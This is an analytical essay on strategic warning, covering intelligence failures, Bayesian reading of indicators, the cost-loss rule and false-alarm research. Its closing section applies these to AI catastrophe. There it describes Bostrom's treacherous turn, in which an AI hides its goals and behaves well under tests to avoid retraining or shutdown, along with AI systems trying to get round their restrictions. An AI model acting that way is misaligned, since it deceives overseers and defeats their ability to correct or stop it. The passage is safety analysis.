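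The Biden administration accepted the warning, but the French and German governments did not believe President Putin would invade Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani attributes much of this disbelief to earlier American failures, particularly over Iraq two decades before. The fall of Kabul in 2021 had also surprised the Biden administration. A French insider said the French government considered American intelligence prone to political manipulation.

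Governments that believed the warning still held back part of their response. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an article in the security trade press, notes that the toughest sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after the invasion. The criticism is reasonable for weapons, since armies need time to receive them and learn to use them. It is less persuasive for sanctions, because a government that imposes them early can no longer threaten them as a deterrent.

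### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic, which no enemy planned, came after many general warnings. Britain's national risk assessment put a major public health disaster in its top tier in 2010. In January 2019, the US director of national intelligence warned that the world was still vulnerable to a large-scale outbreak. That October, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners held an exercise about the global spread of a new coronavirus.

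Britain had mainly prepared for influenza. Its 2018 assessment, which later leaked, scored the impact of an influenza pandemic at 5 out of 5 but that of new infectious diseases at only 3. As Ikani explains, influenza is contagious for a shorter time than Covid-19, spreads less often from people without symptoms and could already be treated with antivirals. The general warnings may also have misled governments by focusing more on the disease than on the knock-on effects that would hamper the response. Officials can end up using the old plan when a new threat closely resembles the expected one, even though the plan does not work.

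Specific warning of COVID-19 came late. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) describes how Chinese officials delayed reports of the disease for weeks, while many countries tested too little. The virus was probably spreading in the United States by late January or early February, at levels too low for surveillance systems to detect.

Accounts differ on how strongly American leaders were warned. *Is COVID-19 the end of US hegemony?* describes dire warnings from the intelligence agencies throughout January and February. Dahl reports that when President Trump was first briefed on the virus, on 23 January, the briefer played down the threat. By 7 February, Trump was telling the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than severe flu, but he did not take decisive action.

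Few governments reacted quickly after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* says that some did not want to disrupt livelihoods, while others did not understand what the alarm meant. Responsible Statecraft (2020), a foreign policy magazine, argued that leaders can have legitimate reasons to delay acting on a warning, because the trade-offs are painful. By April 2024, countries had reported more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths, according to Ikani's 2024 review of Dahl's book *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*. Of the six crises, this one most resembles passive loss of control over AI, since there was no attacker whose intentions analysts could study.

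### Which warning matters more

Intelligence scholars disagree about what to conclude from such cases. Jack Davis (2003), a specialist in analytic method long associated with the CIA, argued in *Strategic Warning* that governments can reduce tactical surprise but cannot eliminate it, so warning should aim to limit damage. Attackers learn from past attempts, as defenders do, and even a small change of method may surprise the victim. Leaders therefore need strategic warning to help them choose which dangers to prepare for before there are signs of a specific attack. Davis compared them to homeowners, who can't know when a burglar will come but can install lights, locks and an alarm.

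*Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl, 2013) compares intelligence failures with successes. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research consortium, success depended less on imagination and better analysis than on precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to listen and act. For example, a plot to attack New York in 1993 failed because officials received specific intelligence about it and acted. General warnings give leaders much less to act on. In 2019, the director of national intelligence warned of a pandemic in testimony that also warned about cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change.

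Davis concluded from the public record that, before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence officers had given strategic warning and policymakers had believed it but had not taken adequate protective measures. He suggested that policymakers were unwilling to accept the expense and political inconvenience. Dahl emphasises that none of the warnings that spring and summer referred to the actual plot. Davis's account partly supports Dahl's position, because it describes leaders who believed a general warning and still did too little.

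People who aren't expecting trouble often misread tactical signs. At Pearl Harbor, radar operators spotted the Japanese aircraft about an hour before the attack, but the officer they called assumed the planes were American bombers. Grabo drew a similar lesson from Korea, where analysts who had not expected an invasion mistook the final preparations for it as exercises. Strategic warning can also persuade a government to fund the collection of specific intelligence.

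In one recent case, the two kinds of warning worked together. Proctor (2025) reviewed *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a book of 16 short studies, and found that they generally supported Dahl and that none contradicted him. But in one study, strategic warning about the risks of business acquisitions had led to a new legal framework, which officials later used to act on tactical warnings about the sale of the Norwegian company Bergen AS to a firm connected with Russia.

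Davis and Dahl are partly answering different questions, since Davis wanted to limit damage and Dahl asks what stops an attack. Which approach is more useful also depends on the threat. Dahl's suits the misuse of AI by an organised group, because there is a plot to discover. An unintended loss of control may produce no specific intelligence until it has begun, so preparation would matter more.

### Waiting for certainty

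Copple argues that military planners rely too heavily on "unambiguous warning", which she defined in an interview on the US Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* as knowing what will happen, when and how. She once watched American officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what the term meant without agreeing. She thinks it is dangerous to expect such warning. Israel's plans in 1973 required two days' clear notice. Before Pearl Harbor, the American commanders in Hawaii knew of a war warning issued on 27 November 1941 but waited for clearer information. Copple would base plans on the adversary's posture and readiness for war, even when its intentions are uncertain.

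Copple says little about the drawbacks of acting on uncertain signs. Mobilisation is expensive and alarms the public, and Grabo warned that it could provoke an attack. Copple writes that there have been dozens of failures for every success like Ukraine, but she examines only two historical failures in detail and offers no count. Her case against depending on clear notice doesn't rely on that ratio. If a plan fails without 48 hours' warning, one exception could be disastrous, even if such warning usually arrives.

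### Degrees of success

*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* divides warning failures into those where the intelligence service fails to detect or report a threat and those where policymakers fail to act. Ikani proposes a more detailed scheme with five grades, from complete failure to full success. Ikani grades separately how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning reached decision-makers, and how receptive decision-makers were. Ikani applied the scheme to three cases using 23 public records and other published material.

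| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

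Separate grades help a government repair the right part of the system. In 2015, American intelligence agencies correctly identified Russian hackers in the Democratic Party's computers. An FBI agent then called the party's switchboard, which transferred him to a general help desk. The party did not cooperate fully for another nine months. Better analysis would not have solved that problem. In the Crimean case, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned the EU's highest foreign policy forum, but colleagues dismissed them as hawkish about Russia.

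Ikani also counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success, even though it did not prevent the invasion. This is fair to the intelligence officers, who could not control Putin's decision. But the grades depend on one scholar's judgment, and the middle category, "moderate success/failure", can cover very different performances. Another reader might give Britain more credit for identifying a pandemic as a leading risk ten years in advance.

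### What case histories cannot show

*Early Warning Revisited*, an Israeli military paper, notes that research on strategic surprise has relied mainly on intelligence failures. Historians write more often about leaders who dismissed a warning and suffered for it than about leaders who dismissed one and were right. We don't know how often dismissing a warning is a mistake, so it is hard to judge decision-makers fairly.

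Successful warnings are even harder to find because, as Grabo put it, "A non-event attracts no attention." Suppose that intelligence officers give 20 correct warnings. Leaders ignore eight, and all eight attacks go ahead. Leaders heed the other 12, and the attacker backs down in ten of those cases but attacks in the other two. Historians who studied only the ten attacks would find that leaders had ignored 80 percent of the warnings, when the true figure was 40 percent.

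Dahl's comparison of successes and failures reduces this problem, but it can include only successes that have become public. Proctor notes that the 16 studies of more recent cases in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* rely on open sources, which often cannot establish what an intelligence service knew or when.

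## How certain to be before acting, and what false alarms do to trust

Leaders in past crises usually had incomplete evidence, and several waited for certainty they never got. Decision theory has a simple rule for how sure they needed to be, which is to weigh the chance of disaster against the burden of taking a precaution. When the disaster would be very bad and the precaution is easy to take, a small chance is enough to justify acting, so most alarms will be false. Researchers disagree about how much these false alarms damage trust.

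### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes tornado warnings with four categories that apply equally well to warnings of war. A hit is a warning of a real danger, and a miss is a real danger that nobody warned of. A false alarm is a warning with no danger behind it, and an all clear means there was neither a warning nor a danger.

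Signal detection theory separates the quality of the evidence from the threshold for issuing a warning. Better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms. With the same evidence, lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that set off a warning. The false-alarm ratio, which the US National Weather Service uses to judge its forecasters, is the share of warnings that prove false. When a danger is rare, a system can have a low false-alarm rate but a very high false-alarm ratio.

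### What one sign is worth

Suppose that 1,000 tense situations arise over the years and that 10 of them end in an attack. Before looking at any evidence, an analyst should give each situation a 1% chance of ending in an attack, a starting figure called the prior. Suppose also that an indicator appears in 80% of the situations that end in an attack and in 10% of the harmless ones. It will appear in 8 of the 10 dangerous situations and in 99 of the 990 harmless ones, or 107 in all. Only 8 of those 107 sightings precede an attack, so the chance of an attack after a sighting is about 7.5%, and there are about 12 false alarms for every true one.

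This indicator appears before 80% of attacks and in 10% of harmless situations (its false-alarm rate). Because harmless situations are far more common than attacks, 93% of sightings are false alarms (its false-alarm ratio), and an attack follows only 7%. People who overlook this may hear the 80% figure and think that a sighting makes an attack 80% likely.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer faster if we use odds:

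new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures what warning analysts call diagnostic value. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying the old odds of an attack, 1 to 99, by 8 gives new odds of 8 to 99, or 8 chances in 107. The same rule applies when an indicator fails to appear. The likelihood ratio is then 20% divided by 90%, and the chance of an attack falls from 1% to about 0.2%, provided that collectors could have seen the indicator if it had been present.

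A second indicator with the same two percentages may add a lot or nothing. Suppose the two are independent, meaning that if the analyst already knew whether an attack was coming, seeing the first would not change the chance of seeing the second. The analyst can then multiply the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 99, which raises the chance of an attack to about 39%. But if the second report comes from an embassy that was repeating the first, it would have arrived whether or not an attack was coming. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance stays at 7.5%. An analyst who mistook the two reports for independent would overstate the chance of an attack about fivefold.

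Most pairs of signs fall in between. For example, once the first sign has appeared, the second might follow in 90% of dangerous situations and 45% of harmless ones. The second sign then only doubles the odds of an attack, raising the chance to about 14%.

### Bayes' rule in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have experimented with this method. As Grabo described it, analysts first agree on rival hypotheses with a time limit, such as a full attack, a limited attack or no attack within six weeks. They give each hypothesis starting odds, then judge how likely each new report would be if that hypothesis were true. They calculate the final odds from these estimates. The method requires analysts to consider reports that don't fit the hypothesis they favour, and to say which possibility is most likely instead of just listing several.

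In university experiments on other subjects, people who judged the evidence as a whole usually raised their estimates less than those who used Bayes' rule. This suggests that unaided analysts may be too slow to change their minds. When researchers later applied Bayes' rule to the reports from Korea, they got odds of 3 to 1 by mid-November 1950 that China would intervene on a large scale. Grabo thought that the analysts who had studied the signs most closely would have said perhaps 5 to 1 at the time. Neither figure is strong evidence, because she was guessing years later and the researchers already knew that China had intervened. She warned that such exercises often leave out the irrelevant and false reports that analysts had to deal with.

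Grabo thought the method could go wrong if analysts started from different odds or disagreed about which reports to believe. They might lower their ratings to bring an uncomfortable total into line with what they already felt. She also suspected that the method might make analysts easier to deceive. If an enemy plants ten false signs, they all have a single cause, but an analyst who applies Bayes' rule as if they were independent will multiply the odds ten times.

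The numbers that go into the rule are also uncertain. Grabo pointed out that weather forecasters have long records of similar days, while every warning problem is partly unique. In practice, the 1%, 80% and 10% in the example above would all be somebody's judgment.

### When a small chance is enough

Under the cost-loss rule, a decision-maker should act when the probability of the disaster (*p*), multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid (*L*), is greater than the cost of acting (*C*). This is the same as acting when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. If a precaution would prevent only half the damage, *L* is half the damage.

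Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage and a government could prevent all of it in either of two ways. It could disperse its ships and put its forces on alert for $2 billion, a step it could undo within weeks. Or it could mobilise the whole country for $30 billion. The alert is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%, but full mobilisation is worthwhile only above 30%.

At 7.5% the government should therefore order the alert but not the mobilisation. More than nine in ten alerts will prove unnecessary, but 107 alerts would cost $214 billion and prevent eight attacks that would have done $800 billion of damage. Mobilising 107 times would cost more than $3,200 billion to prevent the same damage. If a second, independent indicator then raises the chance to 39%, mobilisation becomes worthwhile too. A cheap, reversible step is especially useful early on because it gives the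 government time to look for that second indicator.

Some extreme actions cause irreversible harm, for example by provoking the attack they were meant to prevent. Grabo noted that when the danger is nuclear war, leaders may reasonably fear provoking it more than being surprised.

She also gave the best-known example of a small chance that called for action. She thought the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet if anyone had judged, in early December 1941, that a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor was even 10% likely. The cost-loss rule supports dispersal, since moving ships costs far less than losing them. But officials might not have followed the rule, since the commanders in Hawaii already had a war warning and were waiting for something clearer.

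Ordinary language makes it harder to act on small chances. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, found that colleagues who had drafted estimates together understood words such as "probable" very differently. He tried to assign numbers to the words. In one version of his scale, which Grabo reproduced, anything from 1% to 10% is a "near impossibility" and anything from 10% to 40% is "improbable". A 7.5% chance of an attack would therefore be called a near impossibility, and a minister who read that would probably do nothing, even if a 7.5% chance was high enough to justify an alert.

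Grabo thought officials were most receptive to early, thin evidence when they could start with something that took few resources, such as a diplomatic approach. They were less receptive when they would have to call up reservists or reverse a policy they had recently adopted. This roughly matches the cost-loss rule, though reversing a policy may hurt the official more than it hurts the country.

A leader who must justify an action in public may also need proof. In September 1962 an American intelligence estimate wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Grabo argued that a correct estimate would have made little difference, because President Kennedy couldn't confront the Soviet Union without hard evidence that the missiles were there or on their way. She may have understated the value of a correct estimate. A high probability would not have justified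 a confrontation, but it could have justified more reconnaissance flights, which might have supplied the proof sooner.

### The price of a lower threshold

A warning office can use the same two indicators more or less cautiously. The table below applies three rules to the 1,000 situations in the example, treating the indicators as independent.

| Warn when | Attacks warned of (out of 10) | Attacks missed | False alarms | False alarms per true warning |
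|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either indicator appears | 9.6 | 0.4 | 188 | about 20 |
| The first indicator appears | 8 | 2 | 99 | about 12 |
| Both indicators appear | 6.4 | 3.6 | 10 | about 1.5 |

No threshold would let the office avoid both misses and false alarms. It could avoid nearly all misses by warning whenever either sign appeared, but it would raise almost 200 false alarms. If it waited for both signs, most of its warnings would still be false and it would miss more than a third of the attacks.

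The political scientist Richard Betts used this trade-off in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) to argue that intelligence failures are inevitable. A more sensitive warning system reduces the risk of surprise but produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive to the next warning. Lowering the threshold therefore loses some of its benefit. For example, suppose leaders act on every warning under the middle rule but on only 80% of warnings under the most sensitive one. They would then act before 7.7 attacks instead of 8, so the extra warnings would make the country slightly less safe.

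The first step of Betts's argument is arithmetic and is strong, but the second depends on how people react to false alarms. If leaders in the example still acted on 95% of warnings, the sensitive rule would prevent about nine attacks, though it would also cost more.

Grabo shared the worry about credibility, and called the idea that warning officers should always present the worst case "totally erroneous". Yet she wanted them to report even thin evidence that terrorists had a nuclear weapon and meant to set it off in an American city. These positions are consistent because an analyst can report a 5% chance of disaster as 5%, and the size of the possible loss can still justify a response. Routine worst-case warnings, by contrast, make every danger look equally likely.

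### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early laboratory work on the cry-wolf effect and described it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the basic experiment, the experimenter threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock, then called it off. When threatened again, the volunteers showed weaker physical signs of fear. But people can feel less afraid and still take sensible precautions, so this result is only weak evidence about how false alarms affect decisions.

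Later researchers studied decisions directly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. The analysis used the answers of 354 students, who each made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

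A computer advised most of the students whether to salt, recommending it when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of those who got advice also saw the probability. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Computer's threshold | Nights it advised salting | Freezing nights caught (out of 18) | False alarms | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
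| 10% | 56 | 18 | 38 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 16 | 29 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 18 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 8 | 2.76 |

Students' trust in the computer's advice rose as false alarms fell, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. Trust was highest for the computer that missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so it is a poor measure of how well a warning system protects people. Students followed the advice most closely at the middle thresholds, and they made their worst decisions when the computer advised salting nearly every night.

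Stating the probability helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students who saw only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice. When the computer kept the 20% threshold but also showed the probability, the expected cost of students' decisions fell from about $1,050 a night to $991. The best possible figure was $920. Students also followed the advice more often and seemed to trust it more, though the difference in trust could have been due to chance.

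The experiment tested only a narrow range of false alarms. Between 53% and 68% of the computer's warnings were false, compared with 93% in the example of a rare attack. The students also saw the result every morning and had little at stake beyond a small cash prize.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found a similar pattern with a different game. In the main study, 240 students at two American universities each played 100 rounds. In each round, a student could pay for protection against losing 100 tokens or take the risk. The chance of a loss averaged 50%. When protection cost 75 tokens, taking the risk was usually better, so a student needed a good reason to pay.

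When a forecast justified paying for protection, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation to pay. False alarms made both groups less likely to act on later warnings, but the effect was larger for those who saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok suggest that a recommendation without a probability implies more certainty than the forecaster has, so people lose more faith in it when it turns out wrong.

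Recommendations worked slightly better when they told students to carry on as usual. Students who saw both a probability and a recommendation did nearly as well as the better group in each situation. In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok explained to students how the computer worked out its recommendations, but found little evidence that the explanation could replace giving the probability.

Low probabilities are an important exception. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, LeClerc found that students who saw a chance of freezing between about 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Salting was the right choice at those odds, but those who saw the probability seem to have thought it was too small to act on. A minister could react the same way when an analyst reports a 7.5% chance of an attack.

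LeClerc suggested comparing such a risk with its normal level. In the example, the analyst could say that an attack is now seven or eight times as likely as usual. Medical researchers have found that comparisons like this lead people to take more precautions, sometimes too many. A minister who hears both the probability and the comparison is less likely to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

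### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings let researchers study false alarms outside the laboratory. About three out of four American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet each one tells people to take shelter at once. Earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found that false alarms did not change how people behaved. The results of three later tornado studies conflicted.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. But the study did not observe whether people ignored warnings, and areas with many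 false alarms may also differ in ways that its statistical controls did not capture.

Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Each interview took place within about a month of the event. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio. The researchers estimated that each extra percentage point reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 2%, so a county ten points higher would have odds about 18% lower.

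People didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had experienced. Asked to rate how common false alarms were from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although in most of the counties more than half of warnings were false alarms. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act, but we would expect them to be if false alarms reduce trust by teaching people that warnings are unreliable. Perhaps people learn from neighbours or local officials without keeping count, or perhaps the counties differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged readers to treat the result with caution, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

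The largest study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, when the true figure was about 87%. The true percentage in their county did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

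After a false tornado alarm, 44% of respondents said they would be more critical of later warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Many said they felt relieved and grateful when no tornado came, and they were no angrier than they had been during the warning.

Lim and colleagues' larger sample doesn't settle the disagreement. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average false alarm rate was near the maximum. With so little variation, an effect would be hard to detect. They also relied on what people remembered doing or expected to do, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event. But Trainor and colleagues had a much smaller sample, which overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. I put most weight on the two studies that found an effect,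 because one measured casualties and the other measured recent behaviour, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

People may also judge a false alarm by whether the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, for example because a storm weakened. Another 35% described a warning that should never have been issued, and a few said the forecasters had lied. A warning office can't prevent every false alarm, but it can explain afterwards why it issued the warning. The National Weather Service has no formal way to tell the public that a tornado warning was false or why.

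American forecasters have nevertheless tried to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that they had raised the threshold for a warning while their skill stayed the same. As signal detection theory would predict, they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes, and people had less time to take cover. Simmons still saw merit in the change, given the link between false alarms and deaths. The change will save lives only if the gain in trust outweighs the extra misses, which is hard to judge because the studies conflict.

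### The colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government introduced a national terror alert with five levels, rising from green, for a low risk of attack, through blue, yellow and orange to red. The government raised the national level to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003. It used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It never lowered the national level below yellow.

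A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst had no confidence in it. In 2011 the government replaced it with alerts about particular threats, which expire on a set date unless officials renew them.

False alarms were only part of the trouble with the colour scale, which is often cited as an example of crying wolf. When the level rose from yellow to orange, people usually weren't told where the danger was, how likely it was or what they should do. The level also stayed up for too long. At airports, it remained at orange from 2006 until the system ended. A sign that is always present has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a traveller who saw it learned nothing about the risk that day.

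We can't count the scale's false alarms, because although no attack followed the orange alerts of 2002 and 2003, the extra police and guards may have deterred attackers. The case shows that a national warning scale can lose public trust within a few years, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from false alarms and how much from vague ones.

### From familiar hazards to an unprecedented one

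Bayes' rule and the cost-loss rule apply to any danger, including loss of control over AI, but it is hard to find numbers to put into them. If the prior in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first indicator would raise the chance of disaster to only 0.8%, and even the $2 billion alert would not be worthwhile. With a prior of 5%, the chance would rise to 30%, almost enough to justify full mobilisation. Experts can easily disagree by that much about the prior for an event that has never happened. A government could still agree on measures that make sense across most of that range of priors, such as paying for better evidence.

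The cost-loss rule also becomes hard to use when the possible loss is enormous. If we treat human extinction as an infinite loss, any chance of it, however small, seems to justify any precaution, which amounts to routinely warning of the worst case. The rule is more useful for comparing specific actions and the new dangers each might create. Delaying the release of an AI model by a month does little harm and is reversible, whereas seizing another country's data centres could start a war and so would need far stronger evidence. AI companies have their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards.

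False alarms may do more damage when the danger is unprecedented, because there have been no correct warnings to offset them. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes are real, whatever they think of the last warning. But a leader who is warned about losing control of AI has never seen a catastrophe follow such a warning.

Losing some trust in that situation is reasonable, even if the warnings are good. If each warning carries a 7.5% chance of disaster, as in the example, even a system working as designed has about a one-in-five chance of producing 20 false alarms in a row. A leader might begin by thinking it equally likely that the warnings are this good or that they are worthless, meaning that the chance of disaster is 1% with or without one. After 20 false alarms, that leader should be about 80% sure that the warnings are worthless. The cost-loss rule may still favour acting on the next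 warning, because the leader should then put the chance of disaster at about 2.3%, just above the threshold for the $2 billion alert.

The experiments are weaker evidence about leaders than about the public, because the students and householders in them made small decisions for themselves and soon learned the outcome. National leaders have advisers who can explain the evidence, but they must also defend an expensive precaution to people who saw nothing happen. There is some direct evidence that officials can lose faith in warnings too. In May 1940, after a series of postponed attacks, Dutch and French officials disregarded accurate warnings. That is one case from a war already under way, and it doesn't show how often leaders react like this.

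People respond better to a warning that states the probability, and this is probably the most transferable finding. It held in two different games, plausibly because a forecaster who gives a 10% chance has not promised that anything will happen. But the students in both games could check the forecasts against dozens of results. A leader told of a 10% chance of losing control of an AI system has no such record, and has to judge the reasoning behind the number instead.

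## Arguments and expert-made indicator lists for AI catastrophe

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against past cases, so people who want to be warned have to reason about what would come before it. Some conclude that no clear sign will come in time. Others expect many signs, and two groups have listed the ones they think most worth watching.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case against waiting for a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) urged people to start work at once on making AGI safe, and argued that those who preferred to wait until it was visibly close would never agree that it was.

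He began with an experiment from 1968. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, though this would have happened in about 98% of groups if each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone. Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

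Yudkowsky argued that nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to seem calm while they watch how others react. Even though most fire alarms are false, they let people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm. For AGI, he expected signs comparable to smoke under the door but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people would be able to dispute every sign. He was predicting poor receptivity to warnings more than a lack of evidence.

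One reason he gave for why the signs would stay disputable is that experts often feel a technology is far away until it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Two examples can't show how often experts make this mistake. But if they say "fifty years" whether a technology is near or distant, that estimate has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

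There is better evidence that experts can't predict when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky cited a survey, led by Katja Grace, of 352 AI researchers. The typical respondent expected it to take 121 years to reach an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation. A random subset got a slightly different question, about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 44 years.

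Milestones are also hard to interpret. Some people once thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had supposed. Yudkowsky expected this to keep happening, because the impressive tasks that AI can do first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

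Events since 2017 partly support his view. He predicted that just before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems can now do both, and people still disagree about what this means. *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes two essays that circulated in February 2026, one presenting AI as a turning point for civilisation and the other urging readers not to panic. But such disagreement is weak evidence that AGI is near, since people also disagreed when it was far away.

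Embarrassment seems to discourage people less than he expected. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that leading scientists now call for binding international limits on AI and that the heads of AI companies openly describe their systems as unpredictable. People can voice alarm about AI without losing their standing, though they still haven't agreed on what to do.

### How groups come to act without an alarm

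Grace (2021) later disputed the fire-alarm argument, agreeing that fear of looking scared makes groups too slow to react to danger but disagreeing that they need one unmistakable signal before they will act.

She pointed out that real fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then responded readily when someone in a vest told them to go. The evidence is thin: two films, some social media posts about ignored alarms and an account of a 1979 shop fire. But it does show that an alarm doesn't always free people to act.

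In Grace's experience, concern usually builds in steps. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She thought societies had responded to several dangers in this way. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. A few people also raised concerns about recombinant DNA experiments, which led to an international conference, although other scientists opposed them until the end.

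Grace chose cases in which people eventually acted, so the cases don't show how often discussion continues until it is too late. The process also takes time, and she admitted that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

Her most useful point for warning is that people build fire alarms. A university decides in advance that everyone must leave when the bell rings. When it rings, people can walk out because the rules require it, and nobody has to admit to being afraid. A government or company could also decide in advance what it will do when it sees a particular sign from an AI system. Yudkowsky is probably right that no AI development will create agreement by itself, but an institution that has already committed to acting on a particular sign doesn't need everyone to agree.

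### Concealment and short notice

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason why warning signs might be missing. Suppose an AI system has goals that its developers would reject, and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. Its best strategy is to behave well until it is too strong for them to stop. After that, it has no reason to. The developers would see a long record of good behaviour before this change, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

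If Bostrom is right, safe and dangerous systems would pass the same tests, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1. A clean test record would then be as uninformative as the routine reports of calm that Grabo distrusted.

The argument assumes that the system has lasting goals of its own, can tell when people are watching and can hide those goals without slipping up. Systems may not acquire all of these at once. One that tries to deceive people before it is good at it will sometimes get caught, which will warn its developers. Much depends on how long this stage would last and how developers would respond. If they simply trained the system until the visible deception stopped, they might end up with one that deceived them more skilfully.

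Genuine signs could also come too late. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that there would be ample time between the first signs, which he calls canaries, and AI that matches humans. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on an online forum, objects that other experts expect less time and that, if they are right, people should start worrying well before the signs appear.

How much warning time is enough depends on the remedy. An AI company can withdraw a model within hours, but a new law or treaty usually takes years. Six months' notice might therefore give the company strategic warning but be too short for a parliament to act. If AI systems speed up the research behind their successors, warning time will shrink, but passing a law will take about as long as it does now.

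### Signs that might come anyway

People may lose control of AI slowly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* contrasts a quick, open takeover with what some researchers call accumulative loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up until some event sets off a collapse. A slow process gives people more chances to notice, but they may never be able to identify a moment when they lost control.

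Weaker AI systems will probably fail to get round their restrictions before stronger ones succeed. An attempt that developers catch is a warning shot. How much they should learn from it depends on whether the same fault would be more dangerous in a more capable system. This is probably not true of an arithmetic error, but it may be true of a habit of hiding mistakes. People may still draw the wrong conclusion, because a failure that does little harm can make the whole danger look small.

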